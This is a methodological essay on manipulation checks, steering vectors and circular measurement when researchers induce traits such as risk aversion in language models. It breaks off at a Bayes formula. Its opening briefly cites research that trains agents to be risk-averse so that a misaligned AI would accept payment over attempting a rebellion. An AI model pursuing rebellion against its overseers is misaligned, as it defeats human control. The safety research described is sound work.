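# Manipulation checks and circular measurement when a trait is induced in a language model

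## Inducing a trait in a language model, checking it and measuring its effects

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Every model has a default manner, which researchers can change to make it answer more cautiously, for example, or more agreeably. Some do this to create varied characters for a simulated society, some to give a tutoring program a suitable tone, and others to make models safer. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be risk-averse because a risk-averse AI agent with bad aims might accept a modest payment rather than attempt a rebellion that is unlikely to succeed.

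A study that induces a trait in a language model has three parts. The *manipulation* is whatever the experimenter does to induce the trait. The *manipulation check* tests whether the manipulation changed the intended trait. The *outcome measure* is a measurement of the trait's supposed effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know how risk aversion changes the way a model chooses between gambles. She instructs the model to be cautious (the manipulation) and gives it a questionnaire about risk to see whether the instruction made it more risk-averse (the manipulation check). Then she offers it gambles, records its choices (the outcome measure), and compares them with those of the same model without the instruction.

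A risk-neutral agent offered either a sure $40 or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing takes the flip, which is worth $50 on average. An agent is risk-averse if its *certainty equivalent* for a gamble, the sure sum it values exactly as much as the gamble, is below the gamble's average payoff. Dhoot and colleagues set the degree of risk aversion with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−ax), where x is an amount in dollars and a = 0.01. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is then −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)], where E denotes the expected value. For the coin flip, the expectation is 0.5e^(−1) + 0.5 ≈ 0.684, which gives a certainty equivalent of about $38, so the agent takes the sure $40. The same agent turns down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. A model that always picks the safe option is therefore more risk-averse than intended, or has merely learned to pick whatever looks certain.

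The comparison with the unmanipulated model matters because models already have risk attitudes, which can vary with the stakes. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show a risk premium (the discount from a gamble's average value) of about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, while Qwen3 8B stays close to risk-neutral at every scale. A researcher who measured the unmanipulated model at small stakes and the manipulated model at large ones could mistake the effect of the stakes for an effect of the manipulation.

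*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) induced personality traits, checked them and measured their effects. It simulated a social network and gave each agent a system prompt that described its traits at one of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Before any run, it tested every persona on each model with a 120-item personality inventory, and it used a model only if the measured levels rose with the targeted ones. During the runs, a trait scorer rated the agents' public posts. The outcomes were properties of the network, such as polarization.

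*Trait* here means a pattern in a model's outputs that holds across situations, and does not imply inner experience. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, treat risk preference as not directly observable and infer it from repeated choices, as psychologists do with people. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, refer to "emulated" states and traits. In practice, the most important part of the definition is that the pattern holds across situations. Dhoot and colleagues distinguish a standing preference ("I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control") from a rule for one kind of prompt, such as choosing the safer option in a risky decision. A model that had learned only the rule could do well on many gambles but show no risk aversion when the decision came in another form.

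### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A *persona prompt* is text that describes the character the model should adopt. It usually goes in the system prompt, the block of instructions before the user's first message, and does not change the model itself. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) wrote five cautious and five aggressive persona prompts and gave several models the Grable–Lytton scale, a 13-item questionnaire on financial risk tolerance in which higher scores mean more appetite for risk. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with the cautious prompts and 44.6 with the aggressive ones. Prompts gave less control over the exact degree of risk tolerance. When Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices in the prompt and asked the model to continue in the same spirit, more examples did not bring its choices closer to the target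 utility function.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Wang and colleagues generated pairs of lotteries, used a target utility function to pick one from each pair, and trained models to make the same picks. The models matched the target on 85 to 98% of new lotteries when trained with a method that raises the probability of the preferred option relative to the rejected one. Dhoot and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements about risk and resources, and placed it in the system prompt of a frozen copy of the model. A second copy, without the constitution, answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and they trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy. After 500 training steps, the second copy should behave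 as if the constitution were always in its prompt. This worked much better on Gemma models than on Qwen models, although all of them followed the constitution easily when it was in the prompt.

*Steering* intervenes between prompt and weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, the *activations*. A researcher collects texts in which the trait is strong and texts in which it is weak or reversed (the *contrast set*), runs both through the model, and subtracts the averages:

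v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations at one layer on the high-trait texts, h⁻ for those at the same layer on the low-trait texts, and v for the *steering vector*, a direction in the space of activations. While the model later generates new text, the researcher replaces its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the activation the model would have had, h′ is the one it passes to the next layer, and α is a number that sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and zero gives the baseline. Values of α cannot be compared across papers because researchers scale v differently. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) add the raw difference with α = 2. Zhu and colleagues first shrink v to length one and then multiply it by up to 900.

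### The common recipe for a steering vector

Wu and Henriksson follow the "persona vectors" procedure, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Several other papers from 2026 use close variants. For risk aversion, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Write opposed system prompts, one set telling the model to avoid gambles and the other telling it to seek them. Wu and Henriksson, who worked on traits such as humour and impoliteness, used five variants for each direction.
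2. Write questions that give the trait room to appear. Wu and Henriksson used 20 per trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has 40 for each of 53 traits. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, who studied altruism, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas.
3. Sample answers to every question under both kinds of prompt. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, drew three answers per question.
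4. Have an LLM judge, a second language model with a scoring rubric, rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and usually for coherence as well. Answers on the wrong side of 50 drop out.
5. Run the remaining answers through the model, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and compute v at every layer.
6. Choose a layer and a strength. Wu and Henriksson fixed the layer near the middle of each model in advance. Chia and colleagues tried many layers and kept the one with the highest trait score among those that left the text coherent.
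7. Steer the model and evaluate it. Sun and Zhang had it play the Dictator Game, in which it divides $100 between itself and another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

High ratings from the judge in step 4 show that the system prompts worked, since the answers at that stage come from a *prompted* model. They are not a manipulation check on the vector. Step 6 is the first to test whether adding v to the activations of an unprompted model does anything.

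The final evaluation does not have to measure the trait. Wu and Henriksson steered models and had them answer school examination questions, which another judge, GPT-5.2, graded against the examination's own rubric. The humour vector lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is fully an outcome measure because it measures a supposed consequence of the trait on a task that was not used to build the vector.

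### Instruments that yield a trait score

A *trait instrument* is any tool that turns a model's output into a score for the trait. The same tool can be the manipulation check in one study and the outcome measure in another.

Questionnaires are the easiest check to run. Some ask for general self-descriptions, like the Big Five inventories. Others are more specific to the trait, like DOSPERT, which asks how willing the respondent would be to engage in risky activities in finance, health, recreation and other domains. Models can give unnaturally consistent answers. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a model with an extraversion prompt took a standard inventory ten times and scored the maximum of 5.00 on extraversion every time, against a mean of 1.27 with an introversion prompt. The prompt clearly affected the answers, but a maximum score with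 no variation is little evidence of how the model would behave in conversation. The paper therefore also used an LLM judge to classify transcripts of the model conversing with a simulated user.

Scenario tests describe a situation and ask what the model would do. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used one in which the model answers freely and GPT-4o scores the answer for the trait. A judge with a rubric can also score any other text the model produces, such as posts in a simulated network. Behavioural tasks instead record the model's decisions, such as how many dollars it gives away, which gambles it accepts or, in the Columbia Card Task, how many cards it turns over when each card might bring a loss.

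These categories overlap. One item on the Grable–Lytton questionnaire asks respondents to imagine they are on a television game show and choose between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. A researcher who used that item as her check and similar gambles as her outcome would have measured much the same thing twice. The choice of instrument also affects whether a manipulation appears to work. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that fine-tuning for extraversion did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse on the scenario test and on a classifier of writing style.

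### Where one set of materials can do two jobs

The simplest overlap is between a persona prompt and the measured outcome. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 gamble as a rich person, a poor person or someone in between. The rich persona's prompt contained the words "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", and the poor persona's prompt told it to take calculated risks. The poor persona then played sessions 34 times as long. The authors reply, correctly, that nothing in the prompt specified sessions of that length. The size of the gap may well be informative, but its direction follows from the instructions in the prompts.

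The overlaps are harder to see in the steering recipe. The pipeline in *PERSONA* (2026) generates the opposed prompts, the evaluation questions and the scoring rubric from a single trait description, so any slant in the description affects both the vector and its test. The same judge can also be used at several stages. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini to select the answers that defined altruism, to rate the steered answers for altruism and to read off the decisions in the games, and they acknowledge "potential circularity". They also score altruism by projecting activations onto v. This is reasonable when prompts have changed the model, but it would not be a valid check on steering. Adding αv to the activations h gives (h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖², so the score rises by α‖v‖² whatever the model goes on to write.

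Measurement can also be circular when a trait is induced by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested their models on new lotteries from the same generator that had produced the training lotteries. On DOSPERT, the differences between models were clearest in the financial domain and smaller in the ethical, social, health and recreational ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have tuned preferences about financial risk, which is narrower than risk aversion as a trait.

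The results from Zhu and colleagues are harder to interpret. They built one steering vector from word lists ("danger", "gamble" against "safety", "caution") and others from the model's own responses to gambles, then tested all of them on four further gambles. The word-list vector had little effect on the model's choices, whereas the gamble-based vectors shifted them both towards and away from risk. Behaviour may be a better source than vocabulary for finding a risk preference, or the gamble-based vectors may also capture something about how the model answers gamble questions. Those vectors also shifted the model's ratings of how risky 150 everyday acts are, which supports the first explanation, although the researchers picked the best layer for each test from that test's own results.

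Some studies are designed to induce a trait with one set of materials and test the model with another. Dhoot and colleagues excluded two-option menus with numerical probabilities from training because their benchmark had that form. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tests its vectors on 50 prompts not used to extract them, some with a different topic or genre.

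The overlap can account for a large share of an effect. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built vectors from task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", and tested them on tasks that included the Columbia Card Task. After they removed the components that tracked surface cues such as task wording and quantity, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The other 68% need not all be artefact, since turning over more cards is part of taking risks in that game. But a reader who saw only the original effect could not have separated the part that depended on surface cues from the rest. Likewise, the researcher who tests her cautious model on gambles cannot tell from the change alone how much of it reflects the trait and how much reflects the material she used to induce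 it.

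## Finding where the measure reuses the material of the manipulation

Reused material can inflate a result in two ways, and fixing one may not fix the other. One is *statistical circularity*, in which the same data, noise included, are used both to select something and to test it. Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from 200 answers, then uses those same answers to show how well it separates cautious answers from bold ones. The measured separation will partly reflect chance features of the sample, and testing on fresh data removes this inflation.

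*Shared-content circularity* arises when the manipulation and the measure share wording, format, authorship or a definition. Suppose the sure sum is option A in every contrast-set question and every test gamble. A vector that only makes the model more likely to answer "A" will then look like risk aversion. New gambles from the same template will not expose the mistake, because the sure sum is option A in those too. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* draws a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge, in which something already known looks like a discovery.

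### Selecting and testing on the same noise

A well-known demonstration of statistical circularity comes from brain imaging. A scanner typically records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue (voxels), and researchers often select the voxels that respond to some condition and study only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) applied standard versions of this practice to data that did not contain the effect being tested for.

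In their first example, the researchers recorded volunteers' brain activity as they looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the recordings to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then divided the recordings into a training half and a test half, and trained a classifier to identify the kind of object and the task. It was right more than 90% of the time on both. The same steps gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, which was 50%. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, and accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%. The two halves were separate in the first analysis, but the researchers had already used both to select the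 voxels. A researcher working with a contrast set can make the same mistake if she filters the set, or picks the best layer, before she sets test material aside.

The second example was a simulation, so the researchers knew the right answer. A region of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The researchers selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of tests. This found the right region, but noise affected which voxels were included at its edges, favoring those whose response to A was high by chance. The selected voxels therefore seemed to respond more strongly to A than to B, and this false difference was significant at p < 0.01 in the run that the paper presents. Over 100 runs, the difference was significant at the 0.05 level 20 times and at the 0.01 level 9 times, where a valid test would give about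 5 and 1.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the affected analysis could be peripheral or the distortion small.

They proposed that a researcher should, if possible, analyse everything, correct for multiple tests and select nothing. If she has to select, and can demonstrate that the selection would leave the test statistic unbiased if there were no effect, she should use all the data for both selection and testing. Otherwise she should select on one set of data and test on another. Cross-validation, which rotates the test portion through the data, is acceptable as long as she repeats the selection from scratch in each rotation. The policy requires a demonstration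 because intuition about independence is unreliable. For example, selecting voxels by their total response to conditions A and B can bias a test of A minus B, even though it seems harmless. If there are fewer recordings for B, its averages are noisier, so the selection favours voxels whose values in B are high by chance, and the difference is biased downwards.

Selecting on a baseline causes a similar problem, and it is an easy mistake to make with a language model. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after a manipulation. Researchers sort them by their initial rate and find that the slow ones sped up. Suppose an unmanipulated model picks the safe option half the time on each of 100 gambles. A researcher samples one answer per gamble and drops the 50 or so on which the model chose safely, because they leave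 no room for improvement. The recorded baseline on the remaining gambles is 0% safe choices, but the same model, run again without any manipulation, would choose safely on about half of them. The researcher can keep the selection as long as she measures the baseline again on the gambles she retained.

### How far apart pure noise can look

Steering vectors are especially exposed to statistical circularity because activations have so many dimensions. Imagine 100 activations labelled "cautious" and 100 labelled "bold" that do not differ at all. Each consists of 4,096 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has activations of that length.) The average of 100 such activations has a variance of 1/100 in each dimension, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/100. Adding this up over 4,096 dimensions gives an expected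 squared length of 81.92 for the vector v, and therefore

‖v‖ ≈ √(2 × 4096/100) ≈ 9.05

The researcher now measures how far each activation lies along the direction of v. The two group averages differ by exactly ‖v‖ along that direction, and the standard deviation within each group is about 1, so the groups look about 9 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would sort nearly every activation correctly. If she draws 100 new activations per group and uses the same v, the expected gap is zero, with a standard error of √(2/100) ≈ 0.14.

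A smaller contrast set makes the spurious gap larger. With 10 activations per group, the gap is √(2 × 4096/10), or nearly 29 standard deviations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a linear classifier can always separate n points in n − 1 dimensions, however the points are labeled, unless they line up in some special way. Perfect separation of the data a classifier was fitted to is therefore no evidence that the groups differ.

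Real activations are correlated, which lowers the figure. When some directions carry much more variance than others, the calculation has to replace 4,096 with an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions divided by the sum of the squared variances. If that came to 200, the apparent gap would be √(2 × 200/100) = 2 standard deviations. An artefact of 2 standard deviations might be easier to mistake for a real effect than one of 9.

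The warning applies to a common diagnostic that projects positive and negative activations onto a line to see how well the two groups separate. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses the *difference-of-means line*, which it defines as the line through each group's average. A gap between the groups on this line is informative only if the projected activations were not used to compute the line, or if the gap is compared with the one that noise would produce.

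A researcher can estimate the noise gap from her own data by shuffling the labels, rebuilding the vector and scoring it again. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) did this for directions meant to read a concept off a model's activations, keeping the prompts and the rest of the procedure unchanged. The real direction beat the shuffled ones by more than two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of a model and a concept. The paper does not conclude that the other directions carry no information about their concepts. Even beating the shuffled labels would not have shown that a direction tracks the concept, because shuffling breaks the link between label and format as well as the link between label and concept. In the same study, a classifier that only counted words could tell the two sides of the test material apart with a score of 0.993 out of 1, so a direction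 could have scored well by tracking the format of the prompts.

### What a random split leaves in place

The change that a measure records after a manipulation can be written as a sum:

observed change = trait change + shared-material change + error

The researcher wants to know the trait change. The shared-material change would appear even if the trait stayed the same, because the measure responds to some other feature it shares with the manipulation. The error comes from having a finite sample. Statistical circularity biases this error in the researcher's favour. Fresh data make the error average zero again, but if they come from the same source, the shared-material change stays the same.

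With a contrast set, the algebra is short. Let dᵢ be the difference between the high-trait and low-trait activations for pair i. If every pair comes from one template, then dᵢ = t + c + eᵢ, where t is the part due to the trait, c is a part due to the template (the letter A, a stock phrase, a longer answer) and eᵢ is noise peculiar to the pair. Averaging over the training half gives v ≈ t + c. A pair j from the held-out half also contains t + c, so on average its difference along v is

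dⱼ·v ≈ ‖t + c‖²

If the prompts do not move the trait, t is zero and the held-out gap is still ‖c‖². More pairs reduce the noise in the estimate of t + c, but they never separate t from c. A random split tests whether the vector would work on more prompts from this template.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe that learned the format of its training prompts instead of the concept it was meant to detect. The probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, was trained to distinguish prompts that test a model from prompts typical of ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to rigid layout and not to style in general. After the researchers retrained it on prompts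 in which format no longer went together with context, the probe classified the prompts correctly. The activations therefore did contain the distinction, but the probe could separate the first set of training prompts by format alone.

Splitting a contrast set at random by row may put one half of a pair in training and the other in the test. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that this lowered a probe's accuracy at one layer to 0.244, well below chance, because each test row was a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label. When the researchers kept pairs together, accuracy at that layer was 0.56. A researcher with 40 questions, each answered under cautious and bold prompts, should therefore split by question and keep all the answers to a question on one side.

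### Common-method variance in psychology

Psychologists have worried about shared material for over 60 years. If the same employees fill in one questionnaire about their boss and another about their own helpfulness, the scores may rise and fall together partly because some people agree with everything or were in a good mood that day. *Common-method variance* is the variation in scores that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured. In *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003) use a formula that splits an observed correlation in two:

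r(observed) = r(traits) × √(t₁t₂) + r(methods) × √(m₁m₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the shares of variance in the two measures that come from the traits, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares that come from the methods. For typical personality questionnaires, the trait share is 0.391, the method share is 0.247 and the correlation between methods is 0.546. Two unrelated personality traits would then show a correlation of 0.546 × 0.247 ≈ 0.13, and two unrelated attitudes would show one of 0.23. Two perfectly related personality traits would show a correlation of only 0.53, so the same measures can overstate the relationship between traits or understate it.

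*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023), a later review, suggests which overlaps matter most in people. Correlations were 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when one person supplied both ratings as when two people did, though some of that gap may be real information that the second rater lacked. In one analysis, the correlation between job stress and job satisfaction was 0.50, but it fell to 0.21 when the effects of item wording were removed. Studies that used the same number of scale points for both measures found a relationship 39% larger than studies that did not, but the review found no evidence that sharing a type of scale had such an effect. Some researchers think the problem is exaggerated, and one called it an urban legend. Those who take it seriously agree that shared methods can lower a correlation as well as raise it.

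These numbers do not apply to language models, because they describe differences between people, each with their own habits of answering, whereas an experiment on a model compares the same model with and without a manipulation. The structure of the formula still applies. A cautious persona may change how the model answers (more scale midpoints, warnings and refusals) as well as its attitude to risk, and any two measures that respond to those habits will then move together.

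### Whether separation predicts steering

If the gap between the two sides of a contrast set mixes trait, template and noise, it might not predict well whether the steering vector works. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, personas such as pirates, and impersonations of public figures. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, giving 100 activations per side, and built the vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then rated the steered model's answers for the behaviour from 0 to 100, using a separate rubric for each behaviour.

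Separation did not predict the ratings. Across the 50 behaviours, the Pearson correlation was −0.045 (p = 0.756), which accounts for 0.2% of the variance, and the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, was −0.122 (p = 0.397). Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples and found that larger sets gave smaller raw differences in activations but better steering. The noise calculation predicts the smaller differences, since the part of ‖v‖ that comes from noise shrinks as examples are added.

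The null result comes from only fifty behaviours, which leaves a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.24. This rules out a strong linear relationship but not a modest one. The outcome was the final rating rather than the improvement over the unsteered model, so a behaviour that the model shows anyway could score well even with a useless vector. The paper is also inconsistent about what it correlated, describing separation first as the difference in activations between the two sets of examples and later as the difference in their trait scores. If it used trait scores, the finding is that prompts that elicit a trait strongly do not necessarily yield a vector that elicits it strongly.

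Two other studies found the opposite. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 sets of two-option questions and found that steering was more reliable where the two groups separated better along the difference-of-means line. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) used 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. It divided ‖v‖² by the total variance within the two groups, and this ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. Noise inflates this ratio much less easily than it inflates a gap measured along v. In the example with 4,096 random numbers, the ratio would be 81.92/8,192, or 0.01.

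The disagreement may come from the scaling, since a long vector means little if the activations are widely scattered, or it may come from the tests. Bhattarai and Alhanai built each vector from half of a dataset and measured steering on the other half, as the slope of the model's preference for the desired option against the steering strength. That design avoids statistical circularity, but the test questions have the same source and multiple-choice format as the questions used to build the vector. Bas and Novak instead had a judge rate written answers. Separation might predict how well a vector works on its own kind of question but be a poor predictor elsewhere, and no experiment has yet varied the scaling and the test independently. Braun's comparison of seven types of training prompt counts against this explanation. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, so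 part of each reflected the type of prompt, yet they steered about equally well.

In either case, separation is at best a forecast, and the steered model still has to be tested.

### Auditing the overlap

To check for shared content, the researcher lists every text and decision that went into the manipulation and each measure, and traces each one to whoever or whatever produced it. She then compares the manipulation with the manipulation check, the manipulation with the outcome measure, and the check with the outcome measure. The last comparison is easy to forget, but if a questionnaire used as the check shares material with a set of gambles used as the outcome measure, the questionnaire answers will seem to predict the choices in the gambles.

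Suppose a researcher has one model write cautious and bold system prompts, 40 questions that each offer a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and a risk questionnaire. An LLM judge filters the answers to the 40 questions, and she builds a steering vector from those that remain. She checks the vector with the questionnaire and the judge's ratings, and her outcome measure is the steered model's choices on 100 gambles. For each overlap, the last column of the table gives the result she could expect if the model's risk aversion had not changed.

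| What may be shared | In this study | Result with no change in risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Ten of the 100 gambles are also among the 40 questions | Safe choices rise on those ten, through noise or details that entered the vector, and lift the overall average |
| Wording | The cautious prompts and the questionnaire both contain "avoid unnecessary risk" | The model echoes the phrase, so the questionnaire score rises while choices stay the same |
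| Answer format | The sure sum is always option A | Any push towards "A" counts as a safe choice on all 100 gambles |
| Author | One model wrote the prompts, the questions and the questionnaire | The items fit the same stock picture of a cautious person, and scores approach the maximum |
| Trait definition | Prompts and rubric both define risk aversion as preferring certainty | A model that takes a sure $5 over a 75% chance of $600 gets full marks |
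| Judge | The judge that filtered the contrast set also rates the steered answers | If the judge gives extra points for warnings and hedges, they enter the vector and then raise the final rating |
| Activation direction | She projects the steered activations onto v | The score rises by α‖v‖² whatever the model writes |

Some of these overlaps are easy to remove. She can delete the ten repeated gambles, put the sure sum second in half of the questions, have a different judge do the final rating and drop the projection. Finding a new questionnaire by another author takes more work, and choosing instruments at various distances from the manipulation is a separate subject. The definition is the hardest overlap to deal with, because a manipulation and a measure with nothing in common would not concern the same trait. She can instead make the definition precise enough that some cautious answers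 count as wrong. If she uses certainty equivalents to judge the answers, the model in the table fails on the $600 gamble instead of getting full marks.

Where an overlap remains, its effect can often be measured. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark for sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion) and uses the term *template confound* for a feature that changes together with the variable under study but isn't part of its definition. If a design always changes the two together, reanalyzing the same data can't separate their effects, so the paper adds the condition that the original design left out and holds the rest of the template fixed. The benchmark compared objections that users raised at different points, but these also differed in whether they named a particular answer, so the audit varied each feature while holding the other constant.

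In the gamble study, the missing condition has the sure sum as option B. Suppose that before steering, the model chooses the sure sum half the time in either order. Steering raises this to 80% when the sure sum is option A and to 60% when it is option B. If the two influences simply add up, the 30-point rise is the trait change plus the push towards "A", and the 10-point rise is the trait change minus that push. The trait change is then 20 points and the push is 10. With only the original condition, a researcher would have attributed all 30 points to risk aversion. Questions that offer two gambles with identical odds and payoffs would test the assumption that the influences add up. If they do, steering should move those choices towards option A by about 10 points too.

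## Deciding what a manipulation check should show and when to run it

Psychologists use manipulation checks because they usually cannot directly set the state they want to study. A researcher studying anxiety can show people a frightening film, but some may find it silly, so she asks them how anxious they feel. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes three uses for such questions: checking whether participants paid attention, checking whether the treatment produced the intended state, and measuring that state to test statistically whether it caused the outcome.

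The researcher with the cautious model has the same difficulty. She controls the prompt or the vector she adds, but she has to find out how it affected the model's attitude to risk.

### Three questions that one check often has to answer

The researcher might want to know whether the model registered the manipulation at all (*uptake*). In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, participants read about an animal and were then asked whether it had gone to another paddock, gone to live in a forest or become meat. Nine failed at least one of these questions. The equivalent for a persona prompt is to ask the model to describe its character. A steering vector contains no text for the model to restate, so she would instead confirm that her code added the vector at the intended layer and that the output differs from the baseline.

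She also wants to know whether the trait changed, and it is easy to mistake uptake for evidence that it did. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, discuss experiments that try to make people feel in control, or not, by having them recall an event in which they had or lacked control. Asking how much control they had during that event measures whether they chose a memory that fits the instruction. Their current sense of control may not have changed. Likewise, a model with "You are very cautious" in its prompt can answer "How cautious are you?" by repeating the prompt, and some models report a persona correctly but then make choices that don't fit it.

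Finally, a manipulation check should show whether the manipulation changed only the intended trait (*specificity*). A sad film may also make viewers hostile to the experimenter. Bukowski and colleagues found that memories of having control and memories of lacking it also differed in how emotional they were, so a later difference between the groups could come from emotion. A cautious persona might make a model refuse more often, write longer answers or make more arithmetic errors, and any of these could change its choices between gambles.

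A researcher can therefore use a check to answer one question without answering the others. If she reports only that "the manipulation check was successful", readers cannot tell which question she answered.

### What published experiments have checked

Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in the field. Researchers had created the vast majority ad hoc, for a single study, without validating them beforehand. Only a minority had a pilot test or a manipulation check. Bukowski and colleagues report that the sample came from 49 articles and that a third of the manipulations had a check, often a single self-report question.

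The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* reports that 58% of the manipulations came with some evidence of validity, such as a pilot study, a check or a citation to earlier work. The other 42%, or about 146 manipulations, had only *face validity*, meaning that they looked suitable. (Bukowski and colleagues put this share at 48%.) The Association's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science* reports that 9% had both a pilot test or check and a citation for the validation. In VCU News' *An untested foundation?*, Chester said that the validity of the manipulations with only face validity was unknown. He did not conclude that they had failed.

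Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, looked more closely at what the checks measured. They coded a year of articles from one section of the same journal, which contained 143 experiments. Half of the experiments had a check, but only nine (6%) had one that the coders considered genuine. The other checks either gave away the desired answer or tested only uptake, that is, whether participants had paid attention or could recall the instructions. Fiedler and colleagues called a genuine check "diagnostic" only if it also tried to rule out effects on other variables, and very few did. Judging whether a check gives away the desired answer is subjective, and the coders found it difficult. They agreed much more often, in 95% of cases, on which checks tested only attention.

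Both counts come from one social psychology journal, so they are not estimates for research on language models. They show that researchers in a field can treat checks as a mark of rigour while mostly checking whatever is easiest to check. In the survey discussed below, 78% of researchers considered a check necessary in a well-designed experiment.

### What a passed check is worth

Psychologists disagree about whether checks are useful even when they work as intended. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, give the example of a persuasion experiment in which a speaker's commitment to student activities is meant to make her seem likeable. If the audience rates her as more likeable and also agrees with her more, her commitment may also have raised her apparent status or improved the audience's mood, and the likeability rating cannot rule out either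 explanation. Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, goes further and calls checks "at best uninformative", arguing that they are more likely to weaken the test of a causal hypothesis.

Fayant and colleagues also worry that a passed check gives researchers false confidence and discourages them from looking for other explanations, but their evidence for this is weak. They asked 101 researchers at a conference to review an abstract of the persuasion experiment, and half of the copies mentioned a successful check. Certainty that likeability had caused the effect averaged 5.12 out of 10 with the check and 4.53 without it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). Of those who read about no check, 71% thought that adding one would allow a firm conclusion, but only 40% of those who read about a successful check thought that it did. The researchers seem to have valued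 a hypothetical check more than a reported one.

Fiedler and colleagues defend manipulation checks because they test an experiment's premise. The hypothesis has the form "if x changes, y changes", so a manipulation that doesn't change x doesn't test it. For example, one theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel distant. A researcher might test this by comparing how people judge their own group with how they judge another group, but the comparison is relevant only if the other group feels more distant. She can check this by asking participants how often they meet its members.

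Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear which explanations the check is supposed to separate. Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the trait changed) / P(pass if it did not)

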